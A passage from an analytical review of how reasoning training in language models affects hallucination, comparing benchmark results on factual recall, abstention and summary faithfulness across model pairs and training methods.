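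Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate on version 1.1 of the benchmark, 4% at medium effort. Gemini 4 Argon is second, with 4% at high effort, and Artificial Analysis gives the third-lowest rate as 8%. So if the leaderboard also includes Carbon at high effort, Carbon's rate at that setting must be about 8% or more. Argon's result shows that a model can run at high effort and still almost never guess.

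More effort has done no visible harm to Claude Fable 5.2's results. Its accuracy on version 1.1 is 77% at high effort, 78% at extra high and 79% at maximum, with net scores of 64, 65 and 67. Subtracting the net score from the accuracy gives about 13, 13 and 12 wrong answers per 100 questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists 3,000 questions for the test, so a difference of one wrong answer per 100 could be chance. More effort lowered the net score of Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's own tests, so the effect of longer thinking can also differ between models from the same lab.

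## Comparisons of training methods

Longer thinking made several OpenAI models guess more often but had little effect on Claude Sonnet 4, and turning thinking on had opposite effects on models from different labs. Differences in training could explain these results. Some researchers have investigated this by comparing released models, while others trained models themselves and measured what changed. The released models include large ones, but labs change many things at once between a chat model and a reasoning model. Training experiments can change one thing at a time, but most use models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

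### Released models sorted by method

Yao and colleagues tested 12 reasoning models on SimpleQA and TriviaQA and compared each with a non-reasoning counterpart. Qwen3-32B graded the answers. Each arrow points from the non-reasoning model's accuracy to the reasoning model's.

| Training | Counterpart and reasoning model | SimpleQA (%) | TriviaQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-V3, R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
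| | Qwen3-32B, thinking off and on | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| | GLM-4-9B, GLM-4-Z1-9B | 3.5 → 4.5 | 48.2 → 50.6 |
| | GLM-4-32B-Base, GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | MiMo-7B-Base, MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B, DeepMath-Zero | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
| | Qwen2.5-32B, DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| Distillation alone | Qwen2.5-14B, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 5.1 → 5.2 | 64.3 → 58.6 |
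| | Qwen2.5-32B, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B, R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| | Llama 3.3 70B, R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |
| | Qwen3-14B-Base, Qwen3-14B | 7.8 → 5.2 | 60.6 → 62.3 |

All four models trained on worked examples and then with reinforcement learning became more accurate on both tests. Their TriviaQA gains all exceed four standard errors, but two of the SimpleQA gains could be due to chance. Reinforcement learning alone mostly lowered accuracy, by 30 points on TriviaQA for MiMo. Every distilled model's average score across the two tests fell, by between 0.4 and 9.6 points. Yao and colleagues concluded that using both stages in sequence reduces hallucination and that either stage alone tends to increase it.

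However, the groups differ in what their models were compared with. Three of the four models in the top group were compared with a chat model or with themselves with thinking off. The other models were compared with base models. This difference can affect the results. Qwen3-14B, a distilled model, did slightly worse on average than its base model, which counts against distillation. But when Wang and colleagues compared it with itself with thinking off, thinking raised its TriviaQA accuracy by 3.7 points, close to the gain for Qwen3-32B, which had reinforcement learning.

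The models also differ in size. Two of the three trained with reinforcement learning alone have only 7 billion parameters. DeepSeek's much larger R1-Zero was also trained without worked examples, but it matched the finished R1 on SimpleQA. The version fine-tuned on a small set of readable traces did much worse than both. This fits studies reviewed by Hu and colleagues, in which fine-tuning on examples hurt performance on unfamiliar tasks and later reinforcement learning recovered part of the loss.

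In their survey *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) warn that a label such as "RL-only" describes a training recipe but doesn't isolate a cause, because data, rewards and optimization often change together. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but they couldn't afford to repeat the training themselves.

Their scores also don't show how many false answers the models gave. The grading instructions had a separate category for questions a model didn't attempt, but Yao and colleagues report only the share of right answers. The right answers MiMo lost on TriviaQA could have been replaced by false statements, abstentions or reasoning traces that never reached a conclusion.

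### Loops, contradictions and lost calibration

Yao and colleagues had Qwen3-32B read the wrong responses of one model from each group and look for two faults. One was flaw repetition, in which a model keeps rewording the same mistaken idea, sometimes without ever answering. When asked what a character in *House of the Dragon* said about fear, DeepMath-Zero repeated a false quotation until it ran out of space. The other was a mismatch between the trace and the answer. When asked who founded the Red Hot Peppers, a distilled Qwen model settled in its trace on Freddie Keppard, the name in the answer key, but then answered Fred Hager.

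Repetition appeared in about 6% of the wrong responses from GLM-4-Z1-32B, 15% to 18% of those from DeepMath-Zero, and 10% to 18% of those from a distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Mismatches were rarer, at 1% for the GLM model, over 4% for DeepMath-Zero, and between 1% and 2% for the distilled model. The GLM model is more than four times as large as the other two, which may explain some of the difference.

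The two faults can't account for all of DeepMath-Zero's decline. It failed on 65.6% of TriviaQA questions, and at most 19% of those failures showed either fault. The faults therefore appeared in at most about 12.5% of all questions, but accuracy had fallen by 20 percentage points.

Yao and colleagues also measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. They asked the model each question ten times and used the share of answers that matched the most common one as its confidence. If seven of the ten answers named the same person, the confidence was 70%. A well-calibrated model would be right on about 70% of such questions. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

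Calibration error fell from 0.146 to 0.120 in GLM-4-Z1-32B, which went through the full sequence of training. It rose by 0.042 in DeepMath-Zero, by 0.015 in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and by 0.073 in Qwen3-14B. In these three models, agreement among repeated answers became a worse guide to whether the answer was right. That could make abstention harder, because when a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its answers give no sign of uncertainty. But R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, with an error of 0.127, was still almost as well calibrated as the GLM model.

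The models whose parameters changed most during training did not lose the most accuracy, which is evidence against the idea that training on mathematics overwrites stored facts. The GLM model's parameters moved, on average, nearly 300 times as far from their starting values as DeepMath-Zero's, yet the GLM model became more accurate.

### Opposite results for R1 and V3

In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion about reinforcement learning. They also compared R1 with V3, and R1 did worse on all three tests. Higher scores in this table are better.

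| Models | TruthfulQA (%) | HaluEval-QA (%) | HalluQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 53.0 → 45.2 | 70.6 → 51.8 | 59.1 → 51.1 |
| GPT-4o → o1 | 59.0 → 62.4 | 62.6 → 70.2 | 53.1 → 56.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 26.4 → 8.8 | 36.7 → 14.6 | 12.2 → 4.6 |

Both studies tested R1 and V3, so their disagreement must come from the tests rather than from R1's training. SimpleQA and TriviaQA consist of factual questions with answers checked against a key. TruthfulQA has 817 questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, and a fine-tuned version of GPT-3 judges whether each answer is truthful. HalluQA is the same kind of test in Chinese, with 450 questions and GPT-4 as the judge. A model could answer more questions about obscure facts correctly than its predecessor and still repeat more popular myths.

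HaluEval-QA depends less on recall, because the model only has to choose the correct answer from two candidates in the prompt. Guessing would score 50%. R1 scored barely above that, and the distilled Llama scored only 14.6%, which ignorance alone wouldn't produce. Either the false candidates were plausible enough to mislead the model systematically, or many of its responses contained no usable choice. Li and Ng required a particular output format, and they mention incomplete outputs among the causes of R1's errors.

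OpenAI's models are an exception to Li and Ng's conclusion. In Li and Ng's table, o1 scored higher than GPT-4o on all three tests, although only the HaluEval-QA gain is clearly too large to be due to chance. So reinforcement learning doesn't make every lab's models worse, even on these tests.

Li and Ng also read 200 HaluEval-QA items that V3 had answered correctly and R1 had not. Most of R1's mistakes came from a false step in the reasoning. The next most common cause was sound reasoning followed by an answer that didn't match it, as Yao and colleagues had described. In other cases R1 reached the right answer but changed it after further reasoning. The sample contains only questions on which R1 did worse, so it can't show how often the same behaviors helped.

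### Rewards that ignore false steps

Li and Ng blame hallucination on rewards that depend only on the final answer, and give three mathematical arguments. First, learning is erratic on hard problems. If a model is right with probability *p*, the standard deviation of a training update is √((1 − *p*)/*p*) times its average size. The two are equal at *p* = 50%, but at 1% the standard deviation is about ten times the average. Second, the model must keep trying varied answers to find one that gets a reward, which gives it more chances to make things up. Third, a model that always gives the same wrong answer gets zero reward every time, so nothing in the reward pushes it to change.

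These arguments explain why training may fail to remove an error. They don't explain as well why a model would lose a fact it used to get right, especially one that never came up in training.

*LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) offers more direct evidence that training can strengthen false statements. Hallucinations that models had produced during training became much more likely after the corresponding update, while a held-out set of hallucinations showed no comparable rise. The effect was generally strongest on hard questions, where few attempts had succeeded. DeepSeek's scoring formula may explain why. It gives the only right attempt in a group of 16 a score of about +3.9, more than twice what each right attempt gets when four are right. Training then strongly reinforces everything in that attempt, including any false statement made on the way to the right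 answer.

Li and Ng's remedy, which they call factuality-aware step-wise policy optimization, also scores the reasoning. They trained on about 8,000 mathematics problems and 2,000 factual questions that came with relevant Wikipedia passages. For each factual question, training works as follows:

1. The model writes eight attempts, and each earns 1 point for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one.
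2. A program splits the reasoning into sentences, and HHEM compares each with the passages. A supported sentence scores +1, a contradicted one −1, and a neutral one, such as "Wait", 0.
3. The average sentence score is added to the answer score. A right answer with two supported sentences, one neutral and one contradicted earns 1.25.
4. The total is compared with the average for the eight attempts, which decides whether training makes the attempt more or less likely.
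5. For some sentences, that direction is reversed. Training discourages a contradicted sentence even in a good attempt and encourages a supported one even in a bad attempt.

| Starting model | TruthfulQA (%) | HaluEval-QA (%) | HalluQA (%) | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 38.2 → 58.4 | 48.0 → 83.0 | 39.5 → 52.0 | 35.7 → 75.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7 → 54.0 | 38.4 → 64.7 | 32.0 → 50.0 | 51.6 → 74.7 |
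| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 26.4 → 41.1 | 36.7 → 67.1 | 12.2 → 42.0 | 33.1 → 68.3 |

All three models improved at mathematics and on the hallucination tests, so better reasoning doesn't have to come with more false answers. The method also beat ordinary reinforcement learning on the same data, at least for the Qwen base model on HaluEval-QA and MATH-500. The size of the gains calls for caution, because a 7-billion-parameter model that outscores V3 by 12 points on HaluEval-QA has probably learned the form of the task as well as how to answer more factually. The method is also subject to HHEM's mistakes and needs a reference text for every factual question.

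### What happens to "I don't know"

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested abstention more directly in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained four small Qwen and Llama models with reinforcement learning on 40,000 competition mathematics problems and measured how often the models declined unanswerable questions before and after training. Every training question ended with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

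After training, the models declined less often on all three sets of unanswerable questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, went from declining 30% of the word problems in one set to declining 8%. This is probably because every training problem had an answer, so declining never earned a reward. One test problem was to find the number erased from a sequence of consecutive whole numbers, given the average of the rest but not where the sequence began. A model with the standard training assumed that there had been 18 numbers and answered 37.

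Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in models that other groups had trained. Their benchmark, *AbstentionBench*, combines 20 sets of questions, many of which have no definite answer. One question asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without stating the dog's weight. The researchers compared two reasoning models, R1-Distill-Llama-70B and s1.1-32B, with the chat models they came from. The reasoning models abstained correctly 24% less on average, and they did worse even on mathematics and science.

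Both of those models were trained on written traces, so they don't show the effect of reinforcement learning. To study that effect, Kirichenko and colleagues used Tülu 3, whose developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training. Fine-tuning on examples and then on pairs of better and worse responses mostly improved abstention, except on questions with missing context. The last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, made abstention worse. Each copy continues from the one before, so this comparison is close to a controlled experiment. Results for the larger 70-billion-parameter version were consistent with these.

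The models often seem to detect that a question is unanswerable but answer it anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues found expressions of uncertainty in reasoning traces that still ended in a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but fail to abstain. A system prompt describing when not to answer improved abstention in both chat and reasoning models, so at least part of this behavior can be changed without retraining.

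These experiments measure something narrower than recall errors. They use problems that no one could answer because a number is missing, rather than questions about facts a particular model may not remember, such as a birthday. Training can also affect the two kinds of error differently. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), reinforcement learning that targeted direct recall of facts raised accuracy on TriviaQA by 6 to 11 points in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It also helped on two other sets of questions, but SimpleQA scores barely changed. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't always damage recall, and the poor results for MiMo and DeepMath-Zero may reflect what their developers rewarded.

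*TruthRL* (2025) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on answers raised both accuracy and hallucination, probably because the examples included facts the model hadn't learned, which encouraged it to answer even when it lacked the facts. Distillation may carry the same risk, since a small model learns to imitate traces full of facts that only the larger model has stored.

### Rewarding abstention

Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, which restored much of the models' lost tendency to decline such questions. They used OpenAI's o3-mini to make these from ordinary problems, for instance by deleting a condition, and for these problems they rewarded only declining. The table shows how often each model declined unanswerable questions after standard training and after training with the 10% mix.

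| Model | Word problems (%) | Factual questions (%) | Altered competition problems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 81 | 1 → 94 | 1 → 73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 → 85 | 9 → 99 | 2 → 90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0 → 79 | 1 → 70 | 0 → 75 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 4 | 16 → 35 | 0 → 1 |

The smallest model's behavior barely changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training. For the other models, accuracy on solvable problems usually fell by 5 points or less, although it fell by as much as 8 points on one small competition set. When half of the training problems were unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy fell from about 55% to 45%.

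The improvement on factual questions is striking because all the training problems were mathematical. But all the answerable questions in the study were also mathematical, so a model that declines 99% of unanswerable factual questions may have learned to recognize them, or it may now decline factual questions in general.

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) shows how rewarding abstention can make a model abstain too often. Suppose a right answer earns *r*, "I don't know" earns *b*, and a wrong answer earns nothing. A model that is right with probability *p* earns *pr* on average by answering, so training should favor answering when *pr* > *b*.

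The test used grade-school mathematics problems and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that got about 70% of them right. If a right answer earns 1 point, the predicted threshold is therefore about 0.7 points for "I don't know". When the reward was below that threshold, no run ended with the model abstaining on nearly everything. When the reward was high enough, the model ended every run answering at most a fifth of the problems, although it could have solved most of them. A good reward should instead lead a model to answer easy problems and decline hard ones.

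*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model both for abstaining and for identifying what information was missing. The model became competitive with DeepSeek-R1 on unanswerable questions and still performed well on answerable ones.

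*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) compared training methods for reducing hallucination in Qwen3-8B, which initially gave wrong answers to 60.6% of short factual questions. Fine-tuning on well-supported responses lowered this rate by 0.4 points, and training on pairs of better and worse responses lowered it by 3.4 points. Reinforcement learning with an all-or-nothing reward, based on checking answers against retrieved documents, reduced hallucination the most.

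Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 to avoid errors that it makes when it thinks but not when it answers directly. For each question, they sampled six answers with thinking and two without, and scored each against the average of all eight. Correct direct answers raise that average, so a wrong answer reached by thinking receives a larger penalty. This method raised average accuracy on six sets of factual questions from 22.8% to 25.5% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 27.6% to 29.6% for the 8-billion-parameter one. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same questions added only about 0.5 and 0.3 points. But Wang and colleagues' reward treats "I don't know" as a wrong answer, so it doesn't encourage the model to abstain.

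### Applying the results to Gemini and Claude

Google and Anthropic have published little about how they train their models to reason, so outsiders can't confidently place Gemini or Claude in one of Yao and colleagues' groups. Neither company's reasoning models appear in the training experiments. Kirichenko and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is not a reasoning model, but did not test any version of Claude.

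Training that never rewards "I don't know" should encourage guessing in large models as well as small ones, but the size of the effect is much less likely to carry over. The small models in these studies often answer only about 5% of SimpleQA questions correctly, so they store few obscure facts that better reasoning could recover. They may also be worse at judging which questions they can answer, since the smallest model in Shi and colleagues' study was the slowest to learn to decline.

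Two labs that use the same sequence of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning could still end up with very different models because of small choices in training. Changing a tenth of the training problems raised Qwen2.5-7B's rate of declining unanswerable word problems from 1% to 81%. On AA-Omniscience, Gemini 3.1 Pro guessed far less often than Gemini 3 Pro, with almost no change in accuracy. A new reward for abstention would produce that pattern, but Google hasn't disclosed enough to confirm that it added one.

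Yu and colleagues looked for a comparison showing that one specific change improved reasoning and made the same model less reliable on facts. They required both effects to exceed margins chosen in advance, with everything else held fixed. None of the 58 sources they reviewed met that standard, but they add that the trade-off could still exist. To test for it in models the size of Gemini or Claude, a lab would have to train two copies from the same starting point, one with the reasoning rewards and one without, and publish how often each answered correctly, answered incorrectly and abstained.

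## Whether false answers and unfaithful summaries rise together

If reasoning training gave models a single flaw that caused both false answers and unfaithful summaries, the two should rise together within matched pairs. However, the tests described so far provide results on both for only seven pairs.

### Pairs measured both ways

This table shows wrong answers as a share of all questions. Each arrow points from the chat model, or the setting with little or no thinking, to the reasoning model or setting.

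| Pair | Unfaithful (%) | Wrong from memory (%) | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 3.9 → 14.3 | 67 → 62 | HHEM, AA-Omniscience |
| V3-0324 → R1-0528 | 8.0 → 7.7 | 60 → 58 | HHEM, AA-Omniscience |
| GPT-4o → o1 | 1.5 → 2.4 | 45 → 45 | HHEM, AA-Omniscience |
| GPT-4.1 → o3 | 2.0 → 6.8 | 60 → 54 | HHEM, AA-Omniscience |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 4.4 → 4.5 | 38 → 28 | HHEM, AA-Omniscience |
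| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking off → on | 18.6 → 18.2 | 38 → 46 | FaithJudge, SimpleQA |
| GPT-5, little or no thinking → high effort | 4.9 → 1.4 | about 24 → 24 | HHEM, SimpleQA |

None of the seven showed a clear rise in both false answers and unfaithful summaries. R1 and o3 wrote much less faithful summaries than their counterparts but gave fewer wrong answers from memory. With thinking on, the rate of wrong answers rose for one Claude model and fell for the other, by eight to ten points, while the faithfulness of their summaries stayed the same. GPT-5's summaries were more faithful at high effort, and its rate of wrong answers stayed level.

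Cheng and colleagues ran both tests and also found this split in o3. It was less accurate than GPT-4.1 with documents but more accurate on closed-book questions, answering 57% correctly compared with 51.5%. On the closed-book questions, o3 gave wrong answers to about 41% and GPT-4.1 to about 45%, and they declined the rest.

The results differ somewhat if we measure how often a model guesses when it can't answer correctly, which AA-Omniscience calls the hallucination rate. That rate was 7 points higher for o3 than for GPT-4.1, so o3 looks worse on both this measure and summaries. But it was only 1 point higher for R1 than for V3, even though that pair had by far the largest gap in summary faithfulness. It was 7 points higher for R1-0528 than for V3-0324, even though their summaries were equally faithful.

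Seven pairs from three labs can't rule out a modest link. Four of them consist of separately trained models, and none comes from Google.

### Rankings of models

Many more models have both scores without belonging to a matched pair. A rank correlation measures how well two rankings of them agree. Number the models from lowest to highest on each test, take the difference *d* between each model's two ranks, and calculate

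ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of models. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated ones give something near 0.

On its harder test, Vectara reported hallucination rates of 13.6% for Gemini 3 Pro and not far above 3.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2. CodingFleet's copy of Vectara's May 2026 figures for the same test lists 9.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 10.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

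| Model | Rank on summaries | Hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience | Rank on recall | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 1 | 82% | 3 | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 26% | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 50% | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high effort | 4 | 91% | 4 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/60 = 0.4. It is unclear whether Vectara tested DeepSeek-V3.2 with or without reasoning. Without reasoning, that model's rate on AA-Omniscience is 93%, which puts it last on recall and changes the correlation to −0.2. Four models are far too few to show whether false answers and unfaithful summaries rise together.

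Second-hand figures from October 2026 for 19 models give a correlation of about −0.05 between hallucination rates on summaries and on recall, which is effectively no relationship. Gemini 4 Argon stands out with 12.1% on summaries but only 4.3% on recall, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with 4.2% on summaries but between 64% and 97% on recall, depending on the build and the benchmark version. Artificial Analysis itself lists Argon at 4%, so that half of the contrast is solid. The rest is less certain, and the 33-point range is a good reason to compare models only within one benchmark version.

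The next table does that, but it has to use Vectara's original test. The recall rates come from the first version of AA-Omniscience, and the models are those in the pairs above, plus Grok 4.

| Model | Unfaithful summaries (%) | Hallucination rate on recall (%) | Ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 1.4 | 81 | 1 and 8 |
| GPT-4o | 1.5 | 59 | 2 and 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.0 | 80 | 3 and 7 |
| o1 | 2.4 | 69 | 4 and 5 |
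| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.9 | 89 | 5 and 11 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.4 | 52 | 6 and 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 4.5 | 39 | 7 and 1 |
| Grok 4 | 4.8 | 64 | 8 and 4 |
| o3 | 6.8 | 87 | 9 and 10 |
| R1-0528 | 7.7 | 84 | 10 and 9 |
| V3-0324 | 8.0 | 77 | 11 and 6 |
| R1 | 14.3 | 90 | 12 and 12 |

Across the 12 models, the Spearman rank correlation between false answers and unfaithful summaries is 0.31 (Σ*d*² = 198). Unrelated rankings of 12 models would produce a correlation at least that far from zero about one time in three. Counting wrong answers as a share of all questions gives a correlation of 0.26. Adding gpt-oss-120b lowers the original correlation of 0.31 to between 0.17 and 0.26, depending on which effort setting Vectara used.

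Measurement errors pull a correlation toward zero, so the true link may be stronger than the measured one. Most of the error probably comes from the summary scores, because HHEM makes many mistakes. When Jackson and colleagues ran the recall test ten times on a sample of models, the scores barely changed.

### One link that holds for OpenAI's models

Cheng and colleagues' leaderboard covers 15 models and avoids mixing two organizations' methods. Its closed-book half has 2,104 questions with answers in Wikipedia. The researchers kept only questions that five open models had all failed to answer. They expected results on the two halves to diverge, since a model that summarizes documents well may struggle to recall facts, or vice versa.

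The correlation between the two accuracy scores is 0.28, but accuracy isn't quite the right measure because a model can miss a question by declining to answer it. The rate of ungrounded responses has a correlation of 0.43 with the share of closed-book questions answered wrongly, but only 0.05 with the tendency to guess when the right answer isn't available.

Google's three models account for the near-zero correlation. They each declined to answer at most 5% of the closed-book questions, so they guessed on more than 90% of those they couldn't answer correctly. Yet they had three of the four best scores for sticking to a document. Among the other 12 models, the correlation is 0.75, which chance alone would produce about once in 200 tries.

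Leaving out a lab after seeing its results makes it easy to find patterns that aren't there. Gemini 2.5 Flash was one of the two judges, which is a separate reason to doubt Google's scores, but self-preference of the size measured on the earlier version of the test wouldn't remove Google's lead. The 12 remaining models also come from only three labs. The correlation is 0.77 among OpenAI's six models and −0.8 among Anthropic's four. Claude 4.5 Opus declined only 14% of the closed-book questions, compared with 45% for Claude 4 Sonnet, but it was more faithful to documents. Guessing and straying from the text seem to go together in OpenAI's models, but there is little sign of a general rule.

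Even a strong correlation across models wouldn't show that reasoning affects both errors in the same way. Suppose one lab's chat model has 2% unfaithful summaries and 40% wrong answers, while its reasoning model has 4% and 30%. A second lab's chat model has 10% and 80%, and its reasoning model has 12% and 70%. At both labs, the reasoning model has more unfaithful summaries but fewer wrong answers. The rank correlation across the four models is still +0.6, because the second lab's models are worse on both measures. To study the effect of reasoning, researchers have to measure how both error rates change from each chat model to its reasoning counterpart, then correlate those changes across pairs.

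### The Hong Kong study

Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2025) at the University of Hong Kong scored both kinds of error in *Beware AI's Tall Tales*. They tested 37 Chinese and American models in Chinese, with several pairs among them. Twenty were general-purpose models, 15 were reasoning models and two were "unified systems".

The factual half has three kinds of question. Some ask for precise information, such as what day of the week Chinese New Year fell on in 2020, or three real papers to cite in a paragraph about privacy. Others contain a false claim. In one, a user complains about the iPhone they had in 2000, seven years before the first iPhone, and a model responded by recommending a nonexistent "iPhone Nano" from 2005 as a replacement. The third kind has a premise that contradicts the facts, such as a request for the line before the opening line of a famous poem.

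The tasks in the faithfulness half require no outside facts. In some, the model reads an article and judges whether a statement about it is correct. One statement is that excavated gold and silver objects matter more than the written records, a comparison that isn't in the article. Other tasks test whether the model follows instructions, such as to describe the sky without using the word "sky". A model that uses the word has made a mistake without inventing anything, so the faithfulness score measures more than how often summaries are unfaithful.

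Jiang and colleagues marked most answers as right or wrong, gave partial credit where a question had several parts, and converted the results to scores out of 100, where higher is better. They don't give the number of questions, but all 37 faithfulness scores are multiples of 4, as they would be with 25 right-or-wrong questions. If there were 25 questions, each is worth 4 points and a score of 80 has a standard error of 8 points.

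The published table doesn't label models by type. If Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and every entry with thinking on count as reasoning models, and GPT-5's automatic mode is left out, there are 17 reasoning models and 19 general-purpose models. The reasoning models did better on facts, averaging 50 against 42 for the others, and about the same on faithfulness, averaging 78 against 77. However, they also include more of the newest and most expensive models.

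Across all 37 models, the rank correlation between the two scores is about 0.6, far too strong to be chance. Strong models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4 Opus did well on both halves, and older or smaller ones did badly on both. General ability could explain this as easily as a common cause of hallucination, so the pairs are more informative.

| Pair | Factual score | Faithfulness score |
|---|---|---|
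| Claude 4 Opus, thinking off → on | 64 → 73 | 96 → 92 |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro, thinking off → on | 57 → 60 | 88 → 84 |
| Qwen 3, thinking off → on | 51 → 55 | 76 → 76 |
| Grok 3, thinking off → on | 36 → 29 | 84 → 76 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 49 → 52 | 80 → 68 |
| GPT-4.1 → o3 | 59 → 49 | 80 → 100 |
| SenseChat V6 Pro → V6 reasoning | 41 → 37 | 76 → 64 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS → T1 | 44 → 49 | 76 → 80 |
| ERNIE 4.5-Turbo → X1-Turbo | 31 → 47 | 72 → 84 |

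The two scores moved in opposite directions in four pairs, both fell in two (Grok 3 and SenseChat), and both rose in two (Hunyuan and ERNIE). V3 and R1 repeat the earlier pattern of better recall and worse faithfulness. GPT-4.1 and o3 reverse their own earlier pattern. o3's perfect faithfulness score may come from the tasks that test obedience, since o3 did poorly on the other document tests.

The correlation between the changes in the two scores is 0.25 across the nine pairs and 0.79 without o3. Apart from o3, models that gained most on facts tended to lose least on faithfulness, perhaps because some labs train reasoning better than others. But most of the faithfulness changes amount to three questions or fewer, if the test had 25, and only o3's is clearly larger than chance could produce.

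Jiang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models control hallucination well and that their data don't support the idea that longer reasoning increases it. They cite Qwen 3 and Claude 4 Opus, whose overall scores rose with thinking. The overall score averages the two halves, and both rises came entirely from the factual half. R1, Grok 3 and SenseChat scored 5 to 8 points lower overall than their counterparts, so the conclusion is too general even for this study.

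### The case for a shared cause

The best candidate for a shared cause is a learned preference for saying more rather than less. A model that doesn't know a birthday can give a date or decline to answer, and a model summarizing a passage that mentions "the disease" can add "COVID-19" or keep the original wording. Saying less is safer in both cases, but training seldom rewards it. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives no credit for "I don't know", and a preference model may score a summary higher if it includes helpful context. Jackson and colleagues add that benchmarks that reward guessing reinforce overconfidence during post-training.

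False answers and unfaithful summaries rise together most clearly in OpenAI's models. Both kinds of error increased from o1 to o3, and o3 makes more claims overall. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, the OpenAI models that guess most also tend to be the least faithful to a document.

In a second example, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro guesses far less often than Gemini 3 Pro, and its share of unfaithful summaries on Vectara's harder test is also lower, at 10.4% compared with 13.6%. The test uses more than 7,000 articles, so the drop is about six standard errors, although Vectara may have updated its detector between the two measurements.

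Li and Ng's training method rewarded models for reasoning supported by the passages they were given, and it also made the models more truthful on questions asked without a passage. But the models also got better at mathematics, so a general improvement could explain the gain in truthfulness.

If false answers and unfaithful summaries share a cause, anything that makes a model guess more should also make it add more to summaries. Training that rewards abstaining on factual questions should make summaries more faithful, even if the training data contains no summaries. The effect should be largest for benign additions, because the model has to supply those details itself.

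### The case for separate causes

A model makes a recall error only when it lacks a fact or fails to retrieve it, but it can write an unfaithful summary without either problem. A better memory may even make unfaithful summaries more likely, because it gives the model more true details to add that aren't in the source. Declining to answer is the main way to avoid recall errors, but it helps little in summarizing, where the model has to write something and choose what to leave out.

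On this view, the two kinds of error should respond to different changes. Thinking should reduce recall errors when it helps the model retrieve stored facts, but it should improve summaries only when the model uses it to check the text. Rewarding a model for declining to answer should have little effect on its summaries, and training it to stick to its source shouldn't change how often it guesses. Models that know more should make fewer recall errors but add more harmless details that aren't in the source, unless their training discourages such additions.

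Several results suggest that false answers and unfaithful summaries don't always rise together. Thinking cut Claude 3.7 Sonnet's wrong answers by ten points without changing how faithful its summaries were. More effort made GPT-5 guess more often on both SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience, but its summaries were more faithful at high effort than at minimal effort. If effort gave the model a general preference for saying more, its summaries should have become less faithful. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never declined one of Cheng and colleagues' closed-book questions, yet it had the best score of all for sticking to documents.

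Google's newest models show the sharpest contrast between false answers and unfaithful summaries, if the second-hand figure is right. Gemini 4 Argon guesses on about 4% of the questions it can't answer correctly, compared with 91% for Gemini 3 Pro, but 12.1% of its summaries are unfaithful, hardly better than Gemini 3 Pro's 13.6%. If nearly all the guessing disappeared and the summaries stayed almost as bad, a habit of saying too much can't explain most of Gemini's unfaithful summaries.

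Separate causes therefore fit more of the evidence, though OpenAI's April 2025 models are the most likely exception. Both views can be partly right. A preference for saying more could explain many of the benign additions, while errors in long or technical documents come from misreading the text.

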